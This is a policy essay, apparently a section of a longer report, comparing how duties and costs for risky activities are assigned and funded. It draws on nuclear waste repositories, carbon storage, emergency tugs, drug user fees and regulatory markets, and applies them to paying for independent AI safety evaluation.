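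A federal repository in New Mexico supports this explanation. Since 1999 the Department of Energy has buried waste from the nuclear weapons programme in a salt bed near Carlsbad, where local leaders wanted the project. An accident in 2014 stopped disposal for almost three years before the site reopened. The department that failed in Nevada has thus been able to run a repository where the local community agreed to have one.

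Who holds the duty may still affect how hard anyone looks for consent. Posiva's owners had to find a council that would agree, whereas Congress could overrule Nevada and spent years on a site it later wouldn't fund. The department now asks for volunteers, but consent remains difficult even among the states that came forward. In Idaho, where talks continue, much of the opposition concerns the water supply, and the governor has promised to protect the aquifer, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026).

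Geology is a weaker explanation. ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) reports that the rock at Olkiluoto lets little water through and the area has almost no earthquakes. But the United States also has salt, clay and granite, and Congress stopped studying the alternatives to Yucca Mountain because of the cost, before anyone had shown that they were unsuitable. Finland's smaller scale probably did help. It has five reactors and two companies, while the United States has more than 90 reactors in dozens of states.

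Germany shows why a government might still take over the job. Its nuclear companies had to pay for disposal, and by the mid-2010s politicians feared the companies might not have the money when the bills arrived. In 2017 the companies paid €24.1 billion into a state fund, including a surcharge for the risk that costs would rise, and the state took over storage and any further costs. This protected taxpayers if the companies went bankrupt but left them with the risk of delay. The legal target was to choose a site by 2031, but a 2024 study for the federal waste regulator projected that this would not happen before 2074.

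### Why a flat fee weakens care

A producer that pays a fixed fee to hand over its waste has little reason to make the waste easier to deal with. Suppose a precaution costs the producer K and saves S in later disposal costs, and the producer keeps a share s of the saving. A producer that weighs only money takes the precaution when

K < s × S

If better packaging costs $3 million and saves $10 million later, a company that does its own disposal keeps the whole saving, so s is 1 and it buys the packaging. Under the American contracts, the fee depended on how much electricity a company sold. Better packaging would not have reduced the fee, so s was 0. If the government had cut the fee by $4 million for companies with good packaging, s would have been 0.4, which is enough to make the $3 million packaging worthwhile.

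American companies keep much of their fuel in large canisters designed for storage and transport but not for permanent burial. Someone may have to repack the fuel or prove that a repository can take the canisters as they are. The formula predicts this, but the government is partly to blame, because a company can't design a canister for a repository that doesn't exist. The companies also still have to guard the fuel at their own sites, so they still have good reason to store it safely.

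The government could at least have changed the fee to match expected costs. The law required the department to review it regularly, but Cawley (2009), testifying for the Congressional Budget Office, said the department hadn't increased it since 1983. American consumer prices had more than doubled in that time. A higher fee would have protected taxpayers, but it would not have encouraged companies to take more care if they all still paid the same rate per kilowatt-hour.

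### Storing carbon with public money or by obligation

Carbon capture and storage means catching carbon dioxide, usually at a factory or power station, and pumping it deep underground. A storage company won't build a pipeline until it has customers, but a cement works won't install capture equipment until the pipeline exists. Britain decided to use public money to start both at once, and in October 2024 announced up to £21.7 billion over 25 years for its first projects.

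A carbon takeback obligation would instead put the duty on the companies that sell fossil fuels. In *Markets & Mandates*, Boot, Sundvor and colleagues (2025) describe a rule under which producers and importers must store a rising percentage of the carbon dioxide in their products, or pay someone else to store it. They consider introducing it at a small percentage between 2030 and 2035, alongside the existing subsidies and Britain's carbon market.

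Suppose a company sells fuel that will release 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide when customers burn it, and that this year's required share is 5 percent. The company must store

40 million × 0.05 = 2 million tonnes

At £100 a tonne, storage costs the company £200 million, or £5 for each tonne of carbon dioxide in the fuel it sold. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms, so the cost comes to a little over a penny a litre. The sums grow quickly as the share rises, if sales and the price of storage stay the same:

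| Required share | Carbon dioxide to store | Yearly cost | Cost per litre of petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 million tonnes | £200 million | about 1p |
| 20% | 8 million tonnes | £800 million | about 5p |
| 100% | 40 million tonnes | £4 billion | about 23p |

As with the AI fines, the penalty has to be higher than the cost of complying. If it were only £60 for each missing tonne, a company short of storage would pay it and have less reason to help the next site open on time.

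A takeback obligation gives companies a reason to find cheap storage and to sell less fuel. Investors in storage could also count on having customers, as long as they believed future governments would keep raising the percentage. But companies could not have met a strict obligation in 2025, because Britain had no working storage site. There is a good case for public money at the start, whatever happens later.

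*Markets & Mandates* tentatively concludes that the carbon market alone is unlikely to produce enough storage and that an obligation could help. It doesn't rank the obligation against other policies, and its assessment is qualitative, so it can't show that the obligation would be cheaper or more effective than longer subsidies. Some of those consulted feared that Britain would lose industry to countries without such a rule, or that companies would have to buy storage before enough existed. The project's partners included the carbon storage industry's trade association, whose members would gain customers, and a group that campaigns for conditions on fossil fuel extraction. The writers say they kept editorial control.

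### The EU's duty to build storage

The EU has imposed a narrower duty. Its Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 sets a target of 50 million tonnes of yearly CO2 injection capacity by 2030 and requires oil and gas producers to provide it. Each company's share depends on how much of the EU's oil and gas it produced from 2020 to 2023, and the smallest producers are exempt. A company with 4 percent of that production has to provide capacity for 2 million tonnes a year. It can build a site, share one with other producers or sign a contract with a storage developer. In 2025 the European Commission set the shares of 44 companies.

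The Act leaves the penalties to the member states, which must make them effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Two companies with the same shortfall could therefore face very different fines in different states. The Romanian producers OMV Petrom and Romgaz have challenged the obligation at the EU's General Court. A company that expects to win has a reason to postpone spending, and a storage site can take most of a decade to plan and build.

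The duty also applies only to companies that extract oil and gas inside the EU, although the EU imports most of what it uses. A British-style takeback obligation would cover importers too.

The Act requires companies to provide storage capacity but doesn't require anyone to use it. If factories find it cheaper to keep emitting and buy permits, a producer could meet its obligation with an expensive well that receives no carbon dioxide. A law that made AI developers pay for a testing laboratory could fail in the same way if it didn't also require them to submit their models to it.

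### Ships in trouble

A large ship that loses its engine in a storm may hit the rocks within a few hours. Someone has to keep a powerful tug or a clean-up crew ready, which will be idle most of the time.

The United States makes ship operators responsible for arranging oil spill response. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. A tanker operator must have an approved response plan and secure, by contract or another approved method, private contractors able to respond to the loss of the ship's entire cargo. A tanker without a plan can't load or unload oil in American waters. Later rules also required operators to arrange salvage, firefighting and emergency towing, with planned arrival times. Operators' retainers and membership fees provide steady funding for a permanent industry of response companies.

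The Act also covers offshore drilling, where the duty led to some very poor plans. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which federal officials approved, listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live near the Gulf. BP had contractors to call when its well blew out in 2010, but their skimming boats collected only about 3 percent of the oil. BP could afford to pay for the damage. For cases where a polluter can't pay, Congress also keeps a clean-up fund financed by a tax on oil.

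After the tanker *Braer* ran aground off Shetland in 1993, the British government began to charter emergency tugs, and by 2010 it had four around the coast, available all year. That October it announced it would end the service when the contract ran out in September 2011, to save £32.5 million over four years. Ministers argued that rescuing ships was a commercial matter between the shipowner and a salvage company, and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for it.

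The argument was reasonable, since shipowners create the risk and earn the profits. But when ministers cancelled the standby tugs, they didn't require shipowners to replace them. Ministers expected commercial tugs to do the job, although those tugs go where there is paying work, which may be hundreds of miles from the next emergency.

Two days after the announcement, the nuclear submarine HMS *Astute* ran aground off Skye. One of the tugs due to be cut went to help, but it collided with the submarine and damaged it. After protests in Scotland, the government kept a single tug in Orkney, and the oil industry agreed to make one of its vessels available in an emergency. The government has since renewed the Orkney contract several times, but it hasn't restored the tugs in the Channel or the Western Isles. In August 2016 the drilling rig *Transocean Winner* broke away from its tow in a storm and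 ran aground on the Isle of Lewis before the Orkney tug could reach it. The cancelled tug at Stornoway would have been much closer, though it might not have been able to hold the rig in that weather.

Washington State handled the same change better. It had paid for an emergency tug at Neah Bay, near the entrance to the waters leading to Seattle and Vancouver. In 2009 it passed a law requiring shipping companies to provide the tug from July 2010, which kept the tug in place without taxpayer funding.

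### What would carry over to AI

Public AI testing is more like the British tugs than nuclear waste. An idle tug looks like a waste of money until a ship loses its engine, and a testing team may look like one too if it finds nothing alarming for two years. Congress funds the US centre one year at a time, so it is exposed to the same kind of cut. If Congress closed it on the grounds that safety is the developers' responsibility, nobody would automatically have to take over its tests, because the state laws mostly hold developers to their own promises.

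The nuclear case is a poorer guide to whether a government would do the work at all. A repository needs a community willing to host it permanently, and finding one was probably the main obstacle in Nevada. A testing laboratory needs electricity, computers and a few dozen specialists, so state governors are unlikely to oppose it. AISI has tested dozens of models in less time than Finland's regulator took to review one application.

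But a government that missed a deadline might feel even less pressure than the Department of Energy does. The electricity companies had contracts and could sue. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could release its model if the NSA missed its deadline, so it would have no reason to complain. The people at risk from the untested model would have no contract with the NSA, and US law generally protects officials' judgement calls from claims for damages. The model would also already be in use, whereas spent fuel stayed in guarded storage while the government delayed.

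Developers might also take less care. The nuclear waste formula applies if a government test costs every developer the same and replaces the developer's own work. Suppose a month of extra safety training would cost a developer $5 million, save the public testers $1 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm to other people. The developer would gain nothing from either saving unless a fee, a fine or the threat of a lawsuit made it pay for the remaining risk. If passing the test also protected the developer from lawsuits, it would have one less reason to look for dangers the testers had missed.

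No current or proposed law described here transfers the whole duty to the government in this way. AISI's tests add to developers' own testing, and the NSA bill would leave developers' duties under state law in place unless Congress overrode them. There is also no evidence yet that companies cut their own testing when a public body tests the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long safety reports about models that AISI also examined. The danger would arise if a future law treated passing a government test as proof that a developer had done enough.

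Leaving the duty with developers can also fail, because an AI company may not last as long as the risk from its models. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell its model weights, which would be among its most valuable assets. The staff who monitored the model for misuse would have left. If the company had published the weights, thousands of copies would still be in use, with nobody responsible for warning people about a newly discovered danger.

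Unlike Finland's rules for nuclear companies, the three state laws don't require developers to set money aside for this. A legislature could ask each large developer for a deposit big enough to keep its weights secure and its monitoring running for a year or two after a collapse. It could also require developers to preserve their records for the state, as Posiva must. Whoever took over a failed developer's model would need to know how the company trained it, which dangerous abilities its tests had found and which safeguards had already failed.

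## Who pays, and how the cost is passed on

If a state required AI developers to set money aside in case they collapsed, the developers could charge more for their models. The hospitals, banks and individuals who use those models would then pay part of the deposit. A legislature has much less control over who bears the cost than over who is legally required to pay it.

### How much of a charge reaches customers

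Pass-through is the share of a cost imposed on a company that its customers end up paying. In a competitive market it depends on how buyers and sellers react to prices. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers expand their output when they receive 1 percent more. Treating both as positive numbers, the customers' share of a small charge on each sale is

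supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose an AI subscription costs $100 a month and the government charges the seller $1 for each one. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, customers bear 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 percent, of the charge. The price rises to $100.75, so customers buy 0.75 percent less. Sellers keep $99.75 after the charge, 0.25 percent less than before, so they offer 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent less. The price settles there because the two reductions match. The split would be the same if the government collected the dollar from customers.

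If customers could easily switch to a free model, demand elasticity might be 3 instead of 1, and they would bear only half the charge.

Frontier AI is less competitive than the formula assumes, because only a few companies sell the best models. A developer that is selling below cost to win customers may absorb a new charge for years. A developer will also find it harder to pass on a cost that its rivals don't face, because they have no reason to raise their prices.

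Who bears a charge also depends on whether it rises with sales. A flat charge of $50 million a year is the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If the developer already charges its most profitable price, raising it would reduce profit, so investors bear the cost, at least until the charge drives a competitor out of business. Illinois's yearly audit works much like a flat charge. A charge on each subscription, or on the computing power used to answer each question, makes every sale more expensive, so developers will pass most of it on to customers.

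### Three grounds for sending someone the bill

One principle is that whoever creates a risk should pay for controlling it. This principle still holds when a company passes the cost on to its customers, because people buy less of a dangerous product when its price rises, which gives the company a reason to offer a safer one. But the government has to be able to identify who created the risk and collect the money, which is difficult if the company is abroad or bankrupt.

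Another principle is that whoever benefits should pay. Ships pay harbour dues because they use the harbour. In AI, a good test benefits the developer, which can reassure its customers, and every organisation that might otherwise suffer an attack. It would be hard to bill all of those organisations, and they could fairly object to paying for protection from someone else's product.

Taxpayers can also pay, on the grounds that nearly everyone is safer as a result. Taxes can fall more heavily on people with higher incomes, which a charge on electricity or software can't easily do. But a developer that receives free testing has no financial reason to need less of it.

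Governments often start with one principle and end up with another, as Britain and Germany both did with energy costs.

### Britain and Germany move costs to taxpayers

British electricity customers used to pay for almost all of the Renewables Obligation, the certificate scheme with the buy-out price. It added roughly 3 pence to the price of each kilowatt-hour, so a household that used 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year paid about £100, whatever its income. In the Budget of November 2025 the government said that taxpayers would cover 75 percent of the households' share for three years from April 2026. It also ended the Energy Company Obligation, which had paid for a lot of faulty insulation. The Treasury expected the two changes together to cut household energy bills by an average of £150 a year.

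Only the first change moves a cost, with taxpayers now funding most of what households used to pay. Suppliers still have to hand in certificates, and renewable generators still get their subsidy. Ending the insulation duty saves customers money because the work stops. The government added £1.5 billion of public money to its Warm Homes Plan, about what the duty had cost customers in a year. It later gave suppliers until the end of 2026 to finish the work they already owed.

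The new arrangement is better for poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income on electricity and pay less tax. It is also less secure, because the tax funding runs only until March 2029 and a government short of money could then put the cost back on bills.

Germany's dispute began with the gas shortage of 2022, when Trading Hub Europe, the company that manages the country's gas market, bought gas at very high prices to fill storage sites. It later sold much of that gas at a loss. To recover the money, Germany imposed a levy on gas leaving its pipeline network, whether for use in Germany or for export. The levy started at €0.59 per megawatt-hour in October 2022 and had reached €2.50 by July 2024.

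Austria, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary objected to the levy because it raised the price of the gas they were trying to bring in through Germany to replace Russian supplies. They also regarded it as a tariff inside the EU's single market. They had never agreed to the purchase or had any control over its price, though Germany could reply that they were paying as beneficiaries, since full German storage had protected the whole region.

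From January 2025, Germany stopped charging its gas storage levy on gas leaving the country. The levy on German users rose to €2.99 per megawatt-hour, partly because fewer people were now paying it, and a home using 20 megawatt-hours a year owed about €60 before tax. Parliament abolished the levy from 1 January 2026 and covered the remaining €3.4 billion from the federal climate fund. Much of that fund's income comes from carbon prices on petrol and heating fuel, so some of the people who stopped paying the levy still pay for the gas when they buy fuel.

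A country that funded AI testing through a charge on every use of a model could expect a similar complaint from abroad. If American developers passed a US testing charge on to customers in Austria, those customers would be paying for an institution accountable only to the US government.

### Charging online platforms for their own supervision

The EU more directly charges the companies that create the risk. Under Article 43 of its Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The first year's fees totaled about €45 million. The Commission divided the total among the companies largely by number of users, but no company's fee can exceed 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income from the year before.

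Net income is profit, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this left profitable companies to pay more than their share. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees at the EU's General Court. The court ruled on 10 September 2025 that the method for counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it as a delegated act, to which the European Parliament and the member states can object.

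The court annulled the fee decisions but kept their effects in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so the companies got no immediate refund. The Commission said it only had to correct the procedure. The rulings did not overturn the principle of charging companies for their own supervision.

An AI fee with the same cap would exempt some of the companies that need the most supervision. A developer with €20 billion in revenue and €25 billion in costs has no net income, so it would owe nothing.

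### Data centres and the price of power

In PJM's region, AI companies and households are arguing over who should pay for electricity. The price in PJM's capacity auctions rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28, the highest that PJM allowed. Even at that price, the auction left PJM about 6.6 gigawatts short of its target. PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half the cost of three auctions, about $23 billion, to existing and expected data centres.

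Data centres can cause an increase that large without paying most of the bill. Suppose existing customers need 100 gigawatts and the price is $100 per megawatt-day, so they pay $3.65 billion a year. New data centres then add 5 gigawatts of demand and push the price to $200 for everyone. The existing customers now pay $7.3 billion for the same capacity, while the data centres, which caused the whole increase, pay $365 million, or about 5 percent of the total.

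On 16 January 2026, the White House and several governors in the region called on PJM to hold a special auction offering 15-year contracts to new power plants. They wanted data centres to bear the cost unless they had arranged their own new supply or agreed to cut their use in a shortage. The same day, PJM's board announced its own plan, which included a special purchase of new capacity and earlier emergency cuts for large new users without their own supply. The board also wanted to extend the limit on auction prices. It left the question of how to divide the cost to further negotiation, and the federal regulator, FERC, has to approve the rules.

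In March several technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House pledge to pay for the power their data centres need. A binding rule would also have to cover companies that fail. If an AI company signed up for 15 years of capacity and failed after five, its electricity supplier would still owe the power plant for the other ten and would probably try to recover the money from households. A deposit from the AI company could prevent this.

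If the data centres pay, their owners will try to pass the cost on to people who use AI. That is arguably fairer than charging a household just because it is on the same grid.

### What drug companies' fees bought

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on fees from the companies whose drugs it reviews for more than 30 years. In the early 1990s, drug companies complained that new medicines were waiting years for a decision because the agency had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the companies agreed to pay fees and the FDA committed to deadlines.

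The FDA hired about 600 more staff. The General Accounting Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Other changes may have helped, but the agency probably could not have moved so fast without the extra reviewers.

The fee for a full drug application to the FDA was nearly $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year, and the company owes it whatever the agency decides. The company can't apply to a more lenient agency instead, so the FDA doesn't depend on applicants as directly as Gujarat's auditors depended on the firms they audited. Congress also lets the FDA collect the fees only if the agency's ordinary funding stays above a set level, which stops legislators from replacing public money with industry money altogether. Even so, fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the human drugs programme.

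Critics worry more about what the industry gets in return. The law authorising the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies. The next renewal is due by the end of September 2027. The FDA currently aims to complete 90 percent of standard reviews of new kinds of drug within ten months of accepting the application. For the first ten years, the agency could spend the fees on little except making faster decisions, and couldn't use them to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale.

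Deadlines may have affected the decisions themselves. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, the problems would be due more to the deadline than to the fee, and a legislature could adopt either without the other.

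The American AI Security Act would set a deadline for the NSA but wouldn't charge developers a fee. A fee for each model would at least bring in more money when developers submitted more models. A $2 million fee would cover three months' work by the team of 20 evaluators costed earlier. But the NSA couldn't hire and train evaluators in the month when the models arrived, so it would need to collect some of the money in advance.

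### Six ways to pay for AI evaluation

| Route | Who can stop the money? | Who pays too little? | How might a payer gain influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer | Developers that hire nobody | By dropping a critical evaluator |
| Philanthropy | The donors | All developers | By favouring certain topics, or protecting a company they invest in |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Any contributor | Companies that stay out | By shaping the fund's rules |
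| Regulator's fee | The legislature | Developers that are exempt or out of reach | By bargaining over deadlines when the fee comes up for renewal |
| Tax credit | The legislature | Developers that do little safety work | By choosing which work to call safety |
| General taxation | The legislature, often every year | All developers | By lobbying the politicians who set the budget |

Direct payment is the quickest to arrange. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the work led by Faculty. Each company would spend an average of at least $200 million a year, at least 20 times the US testing centre's regular budget, and few governments would spend that much so soon.

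The main pressure on an evaluator may come from its other business with the developer rather than from the testing fee. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and in October 2026 Anthropic listed Accenture among the first firms sending people to its $100 million training programme for engineers. An evaluator with ties like these could lose other work if it upset Anthropic. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was in a similar position because it also earned large consulting fees from Enron.

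More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on the same day as the Accenture announcement. It says that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers and should accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture would have trouble meeting the first condition, unless the joint business is too small to count as significant for a firm of its size. The letter doesn't rule out a developer paying for an evaluation as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, but an evaluator on a fixed fee still has a reason to please the developer if it wants the next contract.

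#### Philanthropy and free computing power

METR avoids that pressure by refusing money from AI companies. It lists foundations, wealthy individuals and AISI among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to its tax filing, cited by CNBC. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years.

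A single source can provide most of the funding for an organisation of this size. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one group of donors. This was more than the total contributions METR received that year, which suggests the money was to arrive over more than one year. If such a group lost interest, METR might have to close a whole line of work.

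Lack of money doesn't seem to be METR's main problem now. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that its three main areas of work could each make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million together. The new commitments are more than four times that total, although METR has since taken on more work, including investigations of AI incidents. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Hiring still depends partly on money, though, because METR has to compete with AI companies' pay.

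METR accepts free use of AI companies' models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, and that OpenAI covered the cost. That is less than 1 percent of METR's new funding commitments, so METR could have paid it itself. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes listed the companies' support among METR's conflicting incentives and said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR has since tightened the rule and can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers.

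AFP reports that, despite the stricter rule, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An investor in one developer could favour tests that embarrass another. METR publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses any conflicts it can't remove, which helps readers judge its reports. But METR can't prove that a donor's preferences didn't affect what it chose to study.

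METR funds its own work, which may have helped it negotiate with Anthropic. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described terms under which six METR employees work with Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can challenge those in public. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Faculty, which it pays, have more limited rights to publish, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval. Funding may not explain the difference, however, because Faculty's work was at an earlier stage and METR had years of experience with Anthropic.

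#### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period, and they could report interference through a protected channel. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

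As an example, they suggest a contribution of 0.05 percent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company spending $100 billion, that is

$100 billion × 0.0005 = $50 million

A company with $19 billion in capital spending, the low end of the range, would owe $9.5 million. If its capital spending doubled, its contribution would double too, without renegotiation.

The pool of 60 evaluators described earlier would cost $24 million a year in pay and overheads, so one $50 million contribution could fund it twice over. Five contributions would total $250 million, enough for 625 specialists at $400,000 each. Nobody could hire that many qualified people quickly, since METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The fund might do better to spend much of the money on training and test facilities in its first years.

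For the company, $50 million is 5 cents on every $100 it invests, so if it objects, the price is unlikely to be the real reason. It may care far more about losing the right to choose its assessor, or about a test delaying a launch, and the fund would also have to overcome those objections.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may spend billions on them without recording any of it as capital spending, because the cloud company owns the buildings and chips. A fund that relied on company accounts could therefore charge the cloud company and miss the developer. Charging for the computing power used to train and run frontier models, whether owned or rented, would fix this, but the fund would have to check figures that companies usually keep secret. The developer of a cheap model like DeepSeek-R1 would pay very little on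 either basis, however dangerous the model was.

The proposal also relies on companies agreeing to join. Every developer benefits if the public trusts AI, even one that pays nothing, so each has a reason to let the others contribute. A member could threaten to leave after a harsh report. The law could make contributions compulsory, which would make the fund resemble a regulator's levy. New York already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the RAISE Act, but the money funds the state's own office, not outside evaluators.

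The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies choose, which is an overstatement because AISI designs its own tests. Such a body could protect evaluators from developers, but it would also have great power over them. An evaluator that fell out with it could lose its accreditation and its income together. Keeping some philanthropic money outside the fund would give that evaluator another source of income.

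#### Tax credits

With a tax credit, the developer keeps control of the work and the public pays part of the cost. Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies tax credits for research into rare diseases. He argues that drug companies already had money and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar.

How much safety the public gets for its money depends on how the credit is designed. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research, and a 20 percent credit leads it to spend $110 million. If the credit covers all of that research, taxpayers pay $22 million for $10 million of extra work, and the developer spends $12 million less of its own money. A credit that applied only to the increase would cost $2 million and give the developer the same incentive to spend each extra dollar. Developers could still exploit that version, for example by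 cutting their safety research one year to make the next year's increase look larger.

A tax credit is worth little to a company with no taxable profit unless the government pays it in cash. Several frontier developers have made large losses, so an ordinary credit would mainly benefit established technology companies.

Arbel acknowledges that it is hard to tell safety research from work that makes a model more capable. He thinks companies would have little reason to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to exploit a modest tax credit. But they might not need such schemes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a tax department will describe the project in whichever way earns the credit. Arbel relies on audits to limit this, but the audits would need some of the same scarce experts who could otherwise be testing models.

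He also suggests a credit for customers who buy certified AI services, perhaps 10 percent of what they spend. This could influence foreign developers that want American customers, much as energy-efficiency credits led appliance makers abroad to redesign their products. With the elasticities in the subscription example, customers would keep about three-quarters of the credit, and sellers would take the rest through higher prices. The credit would not influence models that people download and run for free, because there is no purchase to reward.

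Eyal and Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, would combine both credits with rising tax penalties for companies that don't comply, and spend the penalty revenue on public safety research. That revenue would be unreliable, because if the penalties worked, companies would comply and the research programme would lose its funding.

#### Taxes for the models nobody else will pay to test

General taxation charges no developer for safety testing, not even the richest, but testing some models is hard to fund any other way. A foreign company that publishes its model's weights online may never apply to an American regulator, join a fund or hire an evaluator. Somebody still has to test its model, as the US centre did with DeepSeek's.

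If the law allowed it, money from other developers could pay for tests of models whose makers contribute nothing. A pooled fund could reserve a tenth of its income for these tests, which would be $5 million from each $50 million contribution. Contributors would then be paying to examine a competitor's product, which some might welcome, so someone else should choose which models to test and decide when to publish the results.

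## Designs that combine a duty on developers with public capacity

Most detailed proposals for AI safety place a duty on developers and give the government a role. The government might license private inspectors, reward companies that hire them, supervise an industry body or do part of the testing itself.

### Regulatory markets

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to check them. Every company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which might have the power to fine the company, order an audit or revoke the company's licence. Clark and Hadfield hoped that competition for this work would lead the private regulators to find better ways of detecting danger.

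Careful regulation may cost more than companies will pay for it, so a private regulator can earn more by doing a poor job. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two ways for the government to change this incentive.

In the model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example) but risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings. A careful regulator has a 60 percent chance of catching a company that skips safety work, and slows down those it catches. A lax regulator catches none. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how to behave. The simulation has 50 companies and 50 regulators, which tend to copy peers that earn more.

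Under a "bounty", the government pays a regulator only for catching a reckless company. Under a "vigilant" payment, it pays all regulators for each company they oversee, but takes the money back if the regulator misses reckless behaviour. The table shows what each kind of regulator earns if careful work costs an extra 1 and the government's payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: lax regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: lax regulator |
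|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always reckless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Regulators earn more from careful work than from lax work only when the government uses vigilant payments and companies behave well only under a careful regulator. A bounty of any size fails with those companies because they give a careful regulator nothing to catch. In the simulation, regulators paid by bounty end up lax, and companies take the same risks as they would with no regulators. Vigilant payments lead many regulators to become careful, and companies become less reckless.

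Even vigilant payments don't work perfectly. If companies become safe out of habit, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one earns only 0.2, so regulators begin to cut spending on testing and some companies become reckless again.

The vigilant scheme also depends on the government finding out what a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. If it discovered half of the failures, a lax regulator would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 to make careful work worthwhile. If it discovered one failure in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10. A government with few testers of its own would therefore have to pay private regulators far more, which is a good financial reason to keep a public testing team even in a system that relies on private regulators.

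Bova and colleagues conclude that when nobody knows how large the risks are, a regulatory market would balance safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation would. But their model matches each company with a regulator, so it leaves out the danger that companies might choose a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories could. The main version also defines society's interest as the companies' combined payoff, and counting harm to everyone else would justify stricter checks.

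Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, raises the practical objection that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether private regulators are producing valid results, which would duplicate much of their work. The government could reduce the duplication by re-checking only a sample, but a small sample might contain no cases of a rare and serious danger.

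### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system of oversight. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when the harm came from a customer's misuse of their model. If a criminal used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could still sue the criminal but generally not the developer.

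The certifier would examine the whole company, not just one model. Ball argues that developers change their models almost every week, so a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. A review of the company could also cover models it uses only internally.

Developers would choose their certifier, and certifiers would compete on cost and on how they check compliance, among other things. They might also compete on leniency, and Ball's plan has safeguards against this. The main one, as Thomas describes this kind of system, is that the government can withdraw a certifier's authorisation after a safety lapse by a developer it certified, and every developer it certified then loses its protection. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid careless certifiers and to worry about the conduct of others with the same certifier.

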